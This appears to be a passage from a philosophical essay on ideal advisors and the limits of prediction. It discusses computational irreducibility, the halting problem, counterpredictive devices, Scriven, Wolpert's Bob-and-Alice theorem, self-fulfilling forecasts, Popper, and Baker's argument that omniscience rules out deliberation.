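### Calculating a match without playing it

Even an exact calculation doesn't require the match to take place. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps for the calculation but doesn't limit how quickly they can be carried out. Zenil and colleagues explicitly make an exception for performing every step faster, as a faster computer would. If a computer could simulate every moment of a two-hour match at ten times the speed of play, it would have the result after 12 minutes.

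Having to compute the match step by step therefore does not mean that it must happen in reality. Bedau likewise allows that people can follow a process in the system itself, in a physical copy, or in a computer simulation. Irreducibility alone does not show that some knowledge comes only from the process itself. Even if there is no shortcut to a poem, an advisor who went through the same steps faster than the poet would finish it first.

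A real computer might well run more slowly than a match if it had to track every particle in the match and needed many particles of its own to represent each one. Computers are physical systems, as Wolfram observes, so the laws that govern the players also limit a computer's speed. But nobody has shown that predicting a winner requires this much detail. David Wolpert's theorems concern another limit, on what a computer can predict about a world that contains it.

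A simulation could still let someone know the result of the final before the real one was played, even if, as with simulated lives, a sufficiently detailed simulation would contain conscious players.

Neither objection affects a present-information advisor whose speed has no limit. She can go through any finite number of steps in an instant, so in a deterministic world she can name the winner at kick-off even if the match is irreducible. Irreducibility separates her from the oracle only if we limit her speed, for example by requiring her to be physically possible. She might then finish working out whether the fan should have bought the ticket only after the final, but her answer would be correct and could still serve as a standard.

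### Questions that running the process never settles

The final has to end, so a simulation of it has a finite number of steps. Other processes can go on forever, and simulating them may never produce an answer to a question about them, however fast the simulation runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever.

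Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no general method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A standard proof starts by supposing that such a method exists. Someone could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses the method to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is that the program would stop and stopping if the answer is that it would run forever. If D receives its own text, it does the opposite of the method's answer about D. The method is therefore wrong about D, so it does not work for every program.

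If a program stops, running it for long enough will show that it does. But a program still running after a million steps might stop at the next step or never, and running it longer can't rule out that it will stop later.

The same difficulty arises in John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Zwirn notes that no general method can determine whether a starting pattern will eventually die out or keep some live cells forever. If it dies out, anyone who watches for long enough will see this happen, but if it survives, watching may never prove that it always will.

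Many individual cases are still easy. A single live cell dies at the next step. Four live cells in a square survive forever, because each has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. Tabatabaei Ghomi emphasizes that the halting problem rules out a single method that works for all cases, but not a collection of methods that together cover a wide range of them. That result also depends on unlimited space. A Game of Life on a 10 by 10 board has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰, so it must eventually repeat one, and anyone who could run it for that long would know whether it ever died out.

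Advice about a drink, a ticket or even a whole life concerns a limited period. But suppose A's founders ask whether the club will *ever* become champion in a league that goes on forever, and the present facts and the laws of nature imply that it never will. An advisor who calculates one season at a time will never reach a season that shows this, and neither will an oracle who looks ahead one season at a time. The advisor might find a proof that covers every season at once, but no general method can supply one for every question of this kind. A temporally omniscient advisor knows the answer anyway. A present-information advisor always knows the answers to such questions only if "reasons perfectly" means that she knows everything that follows from the facts she has, including what no calculation could establish.

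## Whether an advisor can predict a world that hears its advice

Telling the fan who will win the final does not change the result, because her ticket has no effect on the match. But if A's coach hears that A will lose with its usual line-up, he may choose another one, and A may win. An advisor who speaks to him therefore has to predict a match that depends partly on her own prediction.

### A light that does the opposite

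A counterpredictive device is a machine that receives a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. Suppose a box has a light and two buttons, marked "on" and "off". At one minute to noon, an advisor has to press one of them to predict whether the light will be on at noon. The box is wired so that pressing "on" keeps the light off and pressing "off" turns it on, so her prediction is wrong whichever button she presses.

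Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that counterpredictive devices are easy to build in a deterministic world, since a computer program only has to swap two values. The advisor's problem therefore doesn't depend on chance or free will. A bystander who sees which button the advisor presses can easily predict the light.

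*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) expresses the advisor's task as an equation. Her prediction P has to equal the device's action A, but the wiring ensures that A = not-P. She would therefore need a P for which P = not-P, and there isn't one. More knowledge wouldn't help. Suppose she always presses "off" when she can't find a solution. Everyone who knows this, including the advisor, can work out that the light will be on at noon. She knows the right answer but can't enter it, because pressing "on" would make it wrong.

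An oracle would do no better. If she foresees that the light will be on at noon and presses "on", the light will be off, so she can't have foreseen it on. Ismael compares such cases with time-travel puzzles. In one from John Earman, a rocket fires a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch turns on if the rocket has detected the returning probe. The rocket seems to fire the probe if and only if it doesn't. The story is consistent only if something goes wrong, such as a fault in the sensor. Similarly, an oracle can foresee the light only if she then presses the button she knows to be wrong, presses neither, or finds that the device has broken.

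### Predictions that nobody announces

Psychologists who worry that people will react to a prediction can usually keep it secret. Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that secrecy is sometimes not enough. He imagined someone to whom surprising a predictor is worth more than the difference in value between her best and worst options. If those options are worth 10 and 4 to her, surprise must be worth more than 6. She also knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to work out the prediction from it.

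Suppose this information implies that she will turn left. She works this out too, and turns right. The information implied something false, so some of it must have been false. If it was all true, it can't have implied either choice. Scriven concludes that the predictor can't make a prediction at all, even one he keeps hidden: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He doesn't think this refutes determinism, because it may still be possible to explain her choice exactly once she has made it.

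Scriven exempts crystal balls and other supernatural foresight from his argument, since they don't rely on data that the chooser could copy. A silent oracle could therefore know what the chooser will do. But if the argument works, a silent advisor with only present information could not know this, provided that the chooser had the same information and could reason equally well.

David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the more one calculates, the more the other has to. Suppose, for simplicity, that each needs one more step than the other takes. If the predictor takes 100 steps, the chooser needs 101, but then the predictor needs 102, and so on, so they can't both finish. The predictor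 is correct if only he finishes, but he can only guess if he doesn't.

Scriven needs a chooser whom no possible predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson allow only that for every predictor there could be a chooser who would defeat him, and that for every chooser there could be a predictor who would succeed. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't help, because a predictor with unlimited time could keep pace with her and both might go on forever.

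Rummens and Cuypers reply that speed doesn't matter if the predictor has to reveal his prediction at a fixed time before the choice. The box with two buttons only has to register which button the advisor presses, without copying anyone's calculation. Replying this way means giving up Scriven's claim about secret predictions, but the more modest claim about revealed predictions is the important one for an advisor who speaks to the person whose behaviour she is predicting.

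### What determinism doesn't guarantee

Ismael argues that nothing inside the world could know the world's complete state, so determinism does not imply that something inside it could in principle calculate the future as Laplace's intellect did.

In Newton's physics, a list of past events alone never determines what happens next, however long the list is, because the pull of a body not on it could always change the result. The list determines the future only if we add that nothing else exists, and nobody inside the world can establish this by collecting more facts.

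In relativity, the missing information is easier to identify. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, and nothing travels faster than light. At kick-off, an advisor in the stadium can't have any information about a solar flare that began a minute earlier, but its radiation will arrive during the match and could in principle disturb the referee's radio. To be sure of predicting the whole match, she would need to know about everything close enough for its light to arrive before the final whistle, and she won't have all of that information until the match is over.

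Ismael goes further and rejects the idea that the flare has already happened and news of it is merely on its way, because observers in relative motion can disagree about whether the flare or the kick-off came first. In her view, information about the total state of the world is information *from* the future. Eternalists may reply that the flare is real whatever the order of events, but this leaves the definition of a present-information advisor unclear. "Every fact up to now" could cover the whole universe at the moment of kick-off, as people in the stadium would date it, or only events whose light has reached the stadium. On the second reading, an oracle might know who will win when a present-information advisor does not, even if determinism is true.

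In the box with two buttons, the advisor's prediction is one of the causes of what she is predicting, so any calculation of whether the light will be on has to include the button she is about to press. This is Ismael's other explanation, and it fits the case better than missing information does. Missing information can't be the full explanation, because no distant flare affects the light, and Rummens and Cuypers's predictor fails even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. People can ignore a prediction's effect on the outcome when they predict an eclipse, because their forecasts don't noticeably move the Moon, but not when they predict how someone will react to hearing the prediction.

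*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. That is reasonable if "predictable" means that somebody could predict the system. A bystander can predict the box, even though the advisor at the buttons can't give it a correct prediction.

### Bob and Alice

David Wolpert has proved more general limits on prediction. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) covers devices that predict, observe or remember things, which can be people, computers or instruments. Each device has a setup, which includes the question it must answer, and ends by answering yes or no.

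Wolpert considers every possible history of the universe that contains the device and obeys the laws of physics. A device can infer whether noon will be cloudy or clear if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?" A guaranteed answer must be right in every history in which the device has that setup, but it can be right by accident.

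His first theorem is that for every device there is something it can't infer. For example, no device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Answering yes is wrong because the answer isn't no, and answering no is wrong because it is. Adding a second device to handle such questions doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device, which can't correctly answer a similar question about itself.

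The second theorem is about two devices, which Wolpert calls Bob and Alice. We ask Bob, "Is Alice answering yes?" and we ask Alice, "Is Bob *not* answering yes?" There are four possible pairs of answers.

| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Is Bob right? | Is Alice right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |

Bob is right if their answers match, and Alice is right if they differ. One of them is therefore wrong each time, so they can't both be infallible about each other. Alice could be infallible about Bob, but only if Bob is sometimes wrong about her. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer the answers of all the others.

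The proof doesn't rely on chaos, quantum physics or limits on computing power. According to Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, it even applies to a computer whose input contains the correct answer. But the devices have to be independent, meaning that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. If asking Bob his question prevented us from asking Alice hers, the contradiction would never arise. Each device also has to answer yes or no, so the definition doesn't cover a device that can refuse to answer.

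In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that the limits on predicting a universe that contains you "always seemed pretty obvious", and adds that it can be useful to spell out the assumptions formally. The theorems don't show that these limits rule out many predictions. Bob might correctly predict every storm and football match for a thousand years and fail only on certain questions about his own answers or Alice's.

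Still, such questions could matter to ideal advisors. The road I should take to the stadium may depend on which road your advisor recommends to you, and her recommendation may depend on what my advisor tells me. If both advisors were independent devices inside the world, they couldn't both be infallible about each other's answers.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Grunberg and Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a published forecast can be correct even if it changes what people do, and Herbert Simon argued the same in a paper on elections that year. According to Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), both papers showed that such a forecast exists if the quantities involved stay within limits and people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

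Suppose that a city publishes a forecast of the share of supporters who will drive to the final. The more traffic people expect, the fewer of them drive. If the forecast share is *p*, the actual share is

R(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*.

Without a published forecast, 58 percent of the supporters would drive. If the city publishes that figure, only 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.468 of them drive, so the forecast is too high by more than 11 percentage points. A forecast *p* comes true if *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. The city can therefore make an accurate forecast by announcing that half the supporters will drive.

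A solution exists for any continuous reaction, not just this one. The actual share can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. Since it changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. The general proof uses a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Suppose half the supporters ignore the forecast and 58 percent of that half drive, while the other half react as before. The actual share who drive is then 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4*p*) = 0.64 − 0.2*p*, and the correct forecast is about 53.3 percent.

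Palacio-Vera's own model, in which people revise expectations that turn out wrong, gives a more hopeful result. If enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding traffic do, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. The forecaster doesn't need to know how far people believe her. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

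Reactions can also be discontinuous. Scriven gives the example of voters who abandon a candidate once he is forecast to win. Say he gets 55 percent of the vote if the forecast gives him 50 percent or less, and 45 percent if it gives him more. Then no forecast is correct, because every forecast of victory leads to defeat and every other forecast leads to victory.

A prediction about one light has only two possible values, so there is no intermediate value at which the forecast and the result could match. The device can react to the prediction in four ways.

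| Reaction | Light after "on" | Light after "off" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | on | on | "on" |
| Always off | off | off | "off" |
| Does as predicted | on | off | both |
| Does the opposite | off | on | neither |

The advisor might try to avoid this problem by giving a probability *q* that the light will be on. If the device then turns the light on with probability 1 − *q*, her forecast is correct when *q* is one half. But if a different device kept the light off whenever *q* was at least one half and turned it on otherwise, no probability would be correct. Scriven likewise notes that people can defy predictions about how often they will do something, as well as predictions about a single choice.

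A device that does whatever is predicted poses a difficulty because either prediction would come true. Palacio-Vera uses bank runs as an example of self-fulfilling expectations. If depositors will withdraw their money only if they expect others to, a trusted forecaster can truthfully predict either a run or a quiet day, so she can't use accuracy to choose which to announce. An oracle who has foreseen a run should also ask whether it happens only because she announces it.

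### Knowledge that a society does not have yet

Karl Popper thought that societies face a limit of this kind. He argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no society can predict its own future history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no society can scientifically predict what it will come to know.

An example supports part of this claim. Suppose that physicists in 1900 had predicted Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity in full detail. They would then have had the theory in 1900. A prediction that nobody will know the theory until 1915 therefore becomes false if it includes the whole theory.

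But a society can predict a lot about its future knowledge without already having it. The day before a final, everyone can predict that people will know the winner the next day. Someone who plans to multiply two large numbers that both end in 5 can know in advance that the answer will end in 5 without knowing the rest. So Popper's argument rules out only predictions detailed enough to contain the discovery itself. The effects of a discovery often depend on its details, so history might still be hard to predict, but this would have to be shown case by case.

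The limit also applies only to a society predicting its own discoveries. A teacher can know which theorem her pupils will learn next week, as long as she doesn't teach it to them sooner.

Popper had offered more technical arguments in 1950. In one, according to Rummens and Cuypers, he used Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof to argue that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. They reply that a better computer could display an error message whenever it was given a question of this kind, and could easily predict that it would do so. They add that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing.

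An advisor who doesn't belong to a society can know its future discoveries. Suppose she knows that in a hundred years chemists will discover that a food someone eats is dangerous. If she tells him and he tells the chemists, they will know it now, so they won't discover it in a hundred years. But her advice to stop eating the food is as good as before, because it depends on what the food does to him, not on when anyone finds out.

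### Silence, distance and conditional advice

An advisor can avoid affecting what she predicts by staying silent, but she also has to avoid acting on her predictions, since people may guess them from her actions. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent rejects a driver with a bad record. The driver realizes that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully and doesn't have one. An advisor who gives people advice can't be silent in this sense, because telling the fan to "buy the ticket" already gives him a clue about who is likely to win.

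The advisor could also stand outside the world. Rummens and Cuypers accept that, under determinism, an outside observer who knew the world's complete initial state and its laws could predict everything. Lonnie-Plus is outside Lonnie's world in this sense, because he is imaginary and has no effect on it. But being outside helps an advisor only while she doesn't communicate. If an observer outside the universe could send the word "on" to the box, the light would stay off and her prediction would be wrong, just as it would be if she were inside.

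An advisor who speaks can still give conditional advice. "If I press 'on', the light will be off" is true whichever button she presses. Lonnie-Plus can likewise tell Lonnie that he will soon feel better if he drinks water and worse if he drinks milk, without predicting which he will drink. If Lonnie ignores this and drinks the milk, that doesn't make either statement false.

The conditions sometimes have to include the effects of the advice. "If you take the north road, you will arrive sooner" may be true when an advisor tells one driver, but false when she tells ten thousand. She could instead say how long each road will take for a given number of cars. That would be true however the drivers reacted, but they couldn't use it to choose a road unless they also knew what the others would do.

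Someone who always does the opposite of what he is told raises a harder problem. If Lonnie were like this, an advisor could get him to drink water only by recommending milk. If his good were whatever an advisor should recommend, milk would be good for him even though it would make him ill. Railton's theory avoids this because it depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to seek, not on what Lonnie-Plus would tell him. An ideal advisor who serves only as a standard can therefore use all three escapes at once, by knowing what would follow from each drink, staying silent and remaining outside the world. An advisor who serves as a guide can use only conditional advice, and even true advice may lead a listener this contrary to choose the wrong drink.

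## Whether an advisor who knows every future act can still deliberate

An advisor who knows the whole future also knows what she herself will do. If she has foreseen that B will win the final, she has presumably also foreseen herself telling the fan to keep her 50. Baker argues that she can't then rationally deliberate about what to advise, because she already knows what she will say. His argument has three premises.

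1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she can't deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about at least one possible act.
3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible act, whether she will do it.

It follows that no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient. This threatens theories such as Michael Smith's, which explain everyone's reasons for action by what such an agent would do or advise. According to Baker, these theories suppose that someone could perform all the activities of ordinary deliberation perfectly at once, including gathering evidence, imagining consequences and correcting for bias. He thinks perfect knowledge would leave no room for the rest.

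### "I will" and "I must"

Isaac Levi summed up the idea behind the first premise as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In his example, if Sam is certain that he won't hand over his wallet, handing it over is not a possibility as far as he is concerned. Kapitan (1984) applied the idea to God in *Can God Make Up His Mind?*, and in later papers he explained it by what an agent regards as open. On his account, an act is open to an agent if her beliefs, taken together, entail neither that she will do it nor that she won't. No act is open to a being who believes every truth about the future. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* suggests that ignorance also helps explain why ordinary people seem free when they deliberate, since their evidence leaves open how they will decide.

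Hunt (1992), in *Omniprescient Agency*, objects that Kapitan confuses what will happen with what must happen. He compares Kapitan's reasoning to an argument that people are said to have made during the bombing of London in 1940: if a bomb was going to kill you, precautions would fail, and if it wasn't, you didn't need any. But someone may survive because she took precautions, so the fact that she will survive doesn't make them pointless.

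Hunt (1996), in *The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, traces the mistake to a slip in logic. It is necessarily true that if the fan will buy a ticket, she will buy one, but it doesn't follow that if she will buy one, she will do so necessarily. A rational agent wouldn't make this slip, so believing that she will do something shouldn't lead her to believe that she can't avoid it. Hunt (1997), in *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, calls it "a total mystery" why rationality would require the second belief.

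Believing that one will do something also differs from intending to do it. Hunt borrows an example from Alvin Goldman in which a man finds a book that correctly predicts everything he does. The book says that in five years he will do something he now has no wish to do. He believes the prediction, but he forms the intention only when his circumstances change.

These examples show that an act someone foresees can still depend on her decision, but they are less convincing as evidence that she can still be making up her mind. The man with the book could go through the motions of weighing his options, but he would know from the start which one he was going to choose.

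### Certainty that doesn't come from deciding

People often know what they will do because they have decided to do it. In another of Hunt's examples, a lecturer who has decided to fail a student, but hasn't yet filled in the forms, knows both that he will fail her and that he could still change his mind. Baker therefore distinguishes knowledge that rests on the agent's own deliberation from knowledge that rests on anything else, such as a brain scan, a psychological law or an oracle's report, and only the second kind threatens deliberation.

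Even then, ordinary knowledge may not rule out deliberation. A writer may know from experience that he won't finish a paper that has no deadline. He can still sensibly deliberate about whether to finish it, since there is a small chance that deliberating will get him to work. Baker accepts this and revises the first premise again: if an agent is *certain* that she will do something, and her certainty doesn't rest on her own deliberation, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.

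The revision doesn't help an omniscient agent. She knows she is omniscient, so she knows that any evidence against her beliefs is misleading, and she has no reason to doubt them.

David Faraci suggested to Baker that the basis of the advisor's certainty might change. At noon she foresees that she will deliberate at one o'clock and act at two. At one o'clock she deliberates, and from then on she knows what she will do because she has decided to do it. Baker replies that the advisor still has all her other grounds for certainty, including the laws of nature, the state of the world and the later effects of her act. She would hold the same belief without deliberating, so the belief never comes to be based on her deliberation.

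### Why an omniscient agent would reason like a fatalist

Baker accepts that Hunt has found a real fallacy, and that intuitions that deliberating is pointless might rest on it. So he tries to derive the fatalist's conclusion for an omniscient agent without relying on the fallacy. Suppose this agent is going to advise the fan to keep her money.

1. Advising is an intentional act, so she will do it only if she decides to.
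2. Because she is omniscient, she believes that she will do it, and that she will do it only if she decides to.
3. She can't give up these beliefs at will. They are certainties, so reconsidering the evidence wouldn't change them, and they don't rest on a decision that she could reverse.
4. While she has these beliefs, she can't rationally decide to do something else instead.
5. She is perfectly rational, so she can't decide to do anything else.
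6. Any other act could then come about only by luck, and in fact it won't. So she can't avoid giving this advice.

For most people, "she will" doesn't imply "she can't avoid it", because they can change their minds and revise their beliefs about what they will do. Baker claims that an omniscient, perfectly rational agent has lost this ability. He grants that she might have been about to give different advice, and would then have been certain of that instead. But once she is certain, she can't make herself certain of anything else.

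The fifth step treats "she can't do this rationally" as if it meant "she can't do this". Baker defends this step by pointing out that people have incoherent states of mind because of wishful thinking, panic or some similar fault, not by choice, and a perfectly rational agent has no such faults.

But this defence may also imply that advisors without foreknowledge can't deliberate. A perfectly rational advisor who sees that water will help Lonnie and milk will harm him can't decide to recommend milk, whether or not she knows the future. That doesn't show she couldn't have compared the two drinks. So an advisor can have deliberated even if she can't decide otherwise. The omniscient agent, however, can't decide otherwise even before she has compared anything.

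### Does an ideal agent need to deliberate?

One reply to Baker is to reject his second premise. Railton argued in a 2004 paper that rational behaviour depends mostly on unreflective dispositions, and that conscious deliberation is a backup for when they go wrong. If so, an agent who never goes wrong would not need to deliberate consciously. Similarly, Descartes said that a being who always saw clearly what was true and good would not need to deliberate.

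Baker answers that the premise requires only the ability to deliberate, which Smith's theory also needs. On one version of that theory, the ideal agent's desires are rational because they would survive her own well-informed criticism. She has to ask, for example, whether she is biased towards the near future or has imagined one outcome more vividly than another, and change her desires if so. That means deliberating about what to want, which makes no sense if she is already certain what she will want.

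A theory like Brandt's could avoid the problem by requiring only that desires survive full information, without also requiring self-criticism. But information might then change a person's desires as a drug would, and it is unclear why the new desires should count as more rational.

### Ways of keeping the omniscient agent

If the agent does have to deliberate, she might set aside what she knows about her own acts while deliberating. Baker compares her to a lecturer who ignores what he knows about his students' taste in music when he marks their papers, because it is irrelevant and might bias him. But on Smith's theory, the right answer is whatever a fully informed agent would choose, so nothing counts as irrelevant or misleading before she chooses. Ignoring information to avoid bias is like aiming into the wind to hit a target, which makes no sense if the target is defined as wherever a perfectly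 straight shot would land.

A defender could instead say that the advisor knows everything the person she advises will do, but not what she will do herself. Baker objects that Smith's advisor is an idealized version of the person she advises, not someone separate. The counterfactuals the advisor has to know include what that person would do if she became ideal, which is what the advisor herself would do.

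If we hid from the advisor that the advisor and the advisee are versions of the same person, the advice would have less authority. I can reasonably want a car dealer to lower his price while thinking that I would have no reason to lower it in his place. Likewise, I may want something for another person in my situation that I would not want for myself.

The advisor could also know everything except what her advisee would do if ideal. That gap rarely matters, but Baker invents a case where it does. Demons are about to torture everyone forever, and the only way to stop them is to drink a potion that makes the drinker ideal. The advisor doesn't know whether an ideal drinker would fight the demons or join them, so she has no advice to give, and the theory implies that there is no fact about whether the advisee should drink. But it seems that an advisor who thought an ideal drinker would very likely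 fight could still recommend the potion, just as the present-information advisor recommends a ticket with a 60 percent chance of winning. She would then be recommending only a good bet, which is less than defenders of omniscience wanted.

Another suggestion is that the agent makes all her decisions first and becomes omniscient afterwards. Her knowledge of what she will do would then rest on her own decisions. But she would have made them without full information, which defeats the purpose of consulting her. She might have recommended the bus journey on which Alice's runaway was killed. Learning about the accident later would not help, because her certainty about her own acts would prevent her from changing her mind.

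If the future is open, the advisor could know every truth and still have choices to make. Baker replies that this would rescue the theory only in worlds where determinism is false. For deterministic worlds, the theory's defenders would have to explain reasons in some entirely different way or say that nobody there has a reason to do anything. He considers both absurd. They could instead look for the person's ideal counterpart in a similar world without determinism, but different laws would govern that counterpart's body and mind, so it is unclear whether she could be the same person.

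Baker also doubts that indeterminism would leave room for deliberation. He says it is still unclear whether an agent can deliberate about doing something if she is certain that there is a 70 percent chance she will do it. This worry is weaker than the one about complete certainty, because a 70 percent chance leaves the matter unsettled and her deliberation may settle it.

Finally, a defender could accept an agent who is as close to perfect as possible. But she could fall short in at least three ways. She could be ignorant of her own future acts, she could know them but be unable to control her desires by reflection, or she could deliberate despite knowing the result, which would make her incoherent. These three agents may give different advice. Baker knows of no scale for comparing such different faults, and without one it would be arbitrary to let any of the three determine people's reasons.

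The laws of nature and the present state of the advisor's brain may together imply what she will do. If so, she can be ignorant of her future acts only if she is also ignorant of some of these facts, or if she fails to draw a conclusion that follows from what she knows, which looks more like irrationality than ignorance.

### Theories that the argument leaves alone

Baker argues only against theories that explain *all* reasons for action through an ideal agent. He takes no position on theories that use an ideal agent to explain something narrower, such as Railton's account of a person's good or Firth's account of moral obligation, though he suspects a similar argument would work against some of them.

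Defenders of these narrower theories, which use an ideal advisor to explain only a person's good, have a reply that Smith lacks. They can appeal to reasons that don't depend on the advisor to justify setting aside some of the advisor's knowledge. Lonnie-Plus also has less to decide than Smith's ideal agent. He needs to want Lonnie to drink water, and he can want that while knowing exactly what he himself will do for the rest of the day. The argument would apply to him only if he had to form his wants by deliberating about what to want.

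### Working out one's own acts from the present

Limiting an advisor to present information may not solve the problem. She would have no direct access to her own future acts, but if determinism is true and her reasoning is unlimited, she could apparently work them out. Her knowledge would then be certain and would rest on physics instead of her own deliberation, so Baker's argument would apply to her as well as to the oracle.

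Hunt thinks an act should seem closed to an agent only if it follows from what she believes about the past, because nobody can now change the past. A vision of the future doesn't have this effect, but Hunt grants that an agent who could deduce her own act from past facts might rightly regard it as unavoidable. On his view, such an agent may even be worse off than the oracle. Kapitan replied that an omniscient being also has *past* beliefs about its future acts, so the oracle's problem would return as soon as she remembered yesterday's vision. Hunt considers this an improvement to the argument, but says it makes the argument depend on an unresolved dispute about whether such beliefs are fixed in the same way as yesterday's weather.

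The present-information advisor may avoid the oracle's problem in two ways. First, many philosophers think that an act can be up to someone even if determinism is true, provided that her own reasoning is among its causes. Second, she may be unable to complete the calculation of what she will choose. If she predicts her choice by weighing the considerations for and against it, she has deliberated, and Baker allows knowledge that rests on deliberation. If she instead simulates her brain cell by cell, the simulation has to include the cells that are running it, and so a simulation of the simulation, in an infinite series that even unlimited speed wouldn't let her finish. She therefore clearly faces the oracle's problem only if "reasons perfectly" means that she knows whatever follows from the facts without having to calculate it.

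If some of her acts depend on chance, she can know only how likely they are, which leaves the weaker worry about the 70 percent chance.

### Reliable news from the future

Foreknowledge also causes difficulties for people who aren't omniscient but learn about the future from an oracle. Many philosophers have thought it poses a special problem for causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about. Gallow argues that the problems are either not real, not about causal decision theory, or already familiar from cases without an oracle.

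In one of Gallow's cases, someone can pay 50 for a bet that returns 150 if a fair coin lands heads, but an oracle tells her that it will land tails. Lewis's version of causal decision theory values the bet by the chances at the time of choice, as 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25, so it recommends a bet that she knows she will lose. Gallow blames the use of chances, not causal decision theory in general. Betting doesn't affect the coin, so we should hold the result fixed when we ask what would happen if she bet. She would lose 50, so she should refuse. The same correction gives the right advice about the fan's ticket.

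Matters are less simple when the choice affects the result. Gallow discusses a pauper who must fight in a battle and could spend his life's savings on armour. His chance of surviving is 90 percent with armour and 10 percent without it. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Suppose he values surviving with his savings at 11, surviving without them at 10, dying with them at 1 and dying without them at 0.

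The pauper knows that he will survive, but not that he will survive whatever he does, because the oracle has seen only the battle that he actually fights, with or without armour. If he decided to save his money because he is going to survive anyway, he would repeat the mistake of the Londoners who saw no point in precautions.

If he is going to buy the armour, buying it is worth 10. Not buying it would give him only a 10 percent chance of surviving, so it would be worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he is not going to buy it, not buying is worth 11, and buying would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

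| | If he is going to buy | If he is not going to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying | 10 | 9 |
| Value of not buying | 2 | 11 |

Let *c* be his confidence that he will buy the armour. Then the values of his two options are

U(buy) = 10*c* + 9(1 − *c*) = 9 + *c*,

U(don't buy) = 2*c* + 11(1 − *c*) = 11 − 9*c*.

Buying is better if *c* is more than one fifth and worse if it is less. If he is 90 percent confident that he will buy, buying has a value of 9.9 and not buying 2.9. If he is 10 percent confident, the values are 9.1 and 10.1. So according to the theory, he should do whatever he already strongly expects to do.

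Other cases have the opposite result. Someone must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If she flips the black coin, she wins 90 on heads and loses 90 on tails. If she flips the white coin, she wins and loses nothing. The oracle says that the coin she flips will land tails. If she is going to flip the black coin, she will lose 90. If she is going to flip the white one, the oracle's report was about that coin, and flipping the black one would have been worth 30 on average. The theory therefore advises against the black coin if she is more than 25 percent confident that she will flip it, and recommends it if she is less confident.

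Gallow agrees that it is a defect if the rational choice depends on what a person expects to choose. But he points out that the same thing happens in an older case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, which involves no foreknowledge. You must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. His predictions are extremely reliable. The more confident you are of going to Aleppo, the more reason you have to go to Damascus, and vice versa. Levi would object to the calculation itself, because he thought people can't assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating about them. If so, the pauper has no *c* to put into the formulas until he has made up his mind.

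Suppose you can have either 1 dollar or 100 dollars, and an oracle says that you will take the 1. Gallow thinks that you should still take the 100, since the prophecy changes neither what you want nor what each choice would give you. Even if you take the 1 and knew that you would, that knowledge didn't make it inevitable. You could have begun to deliberate, formed the intention to take the 100 and become steadily more confident that the oracle was wrong or that you had misremembered her words, until you no longer knew that you would take the 1.

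Baker's omniscient agent can't do this, because she knows that her beliefs are never wrong and can't come to doubt them. But if she is perfectly rational, she will always foresee herself taking the 100 dollars rather than the 1. That is the better choice because 100 is more than 1, not because she foresaw it. An agent like the one in Railton's 2004 paper could take the 100 for that reason without deliberating. Smith's ideal agent, who has to be able to examine and correct her own desires, would still face Baker's objection.
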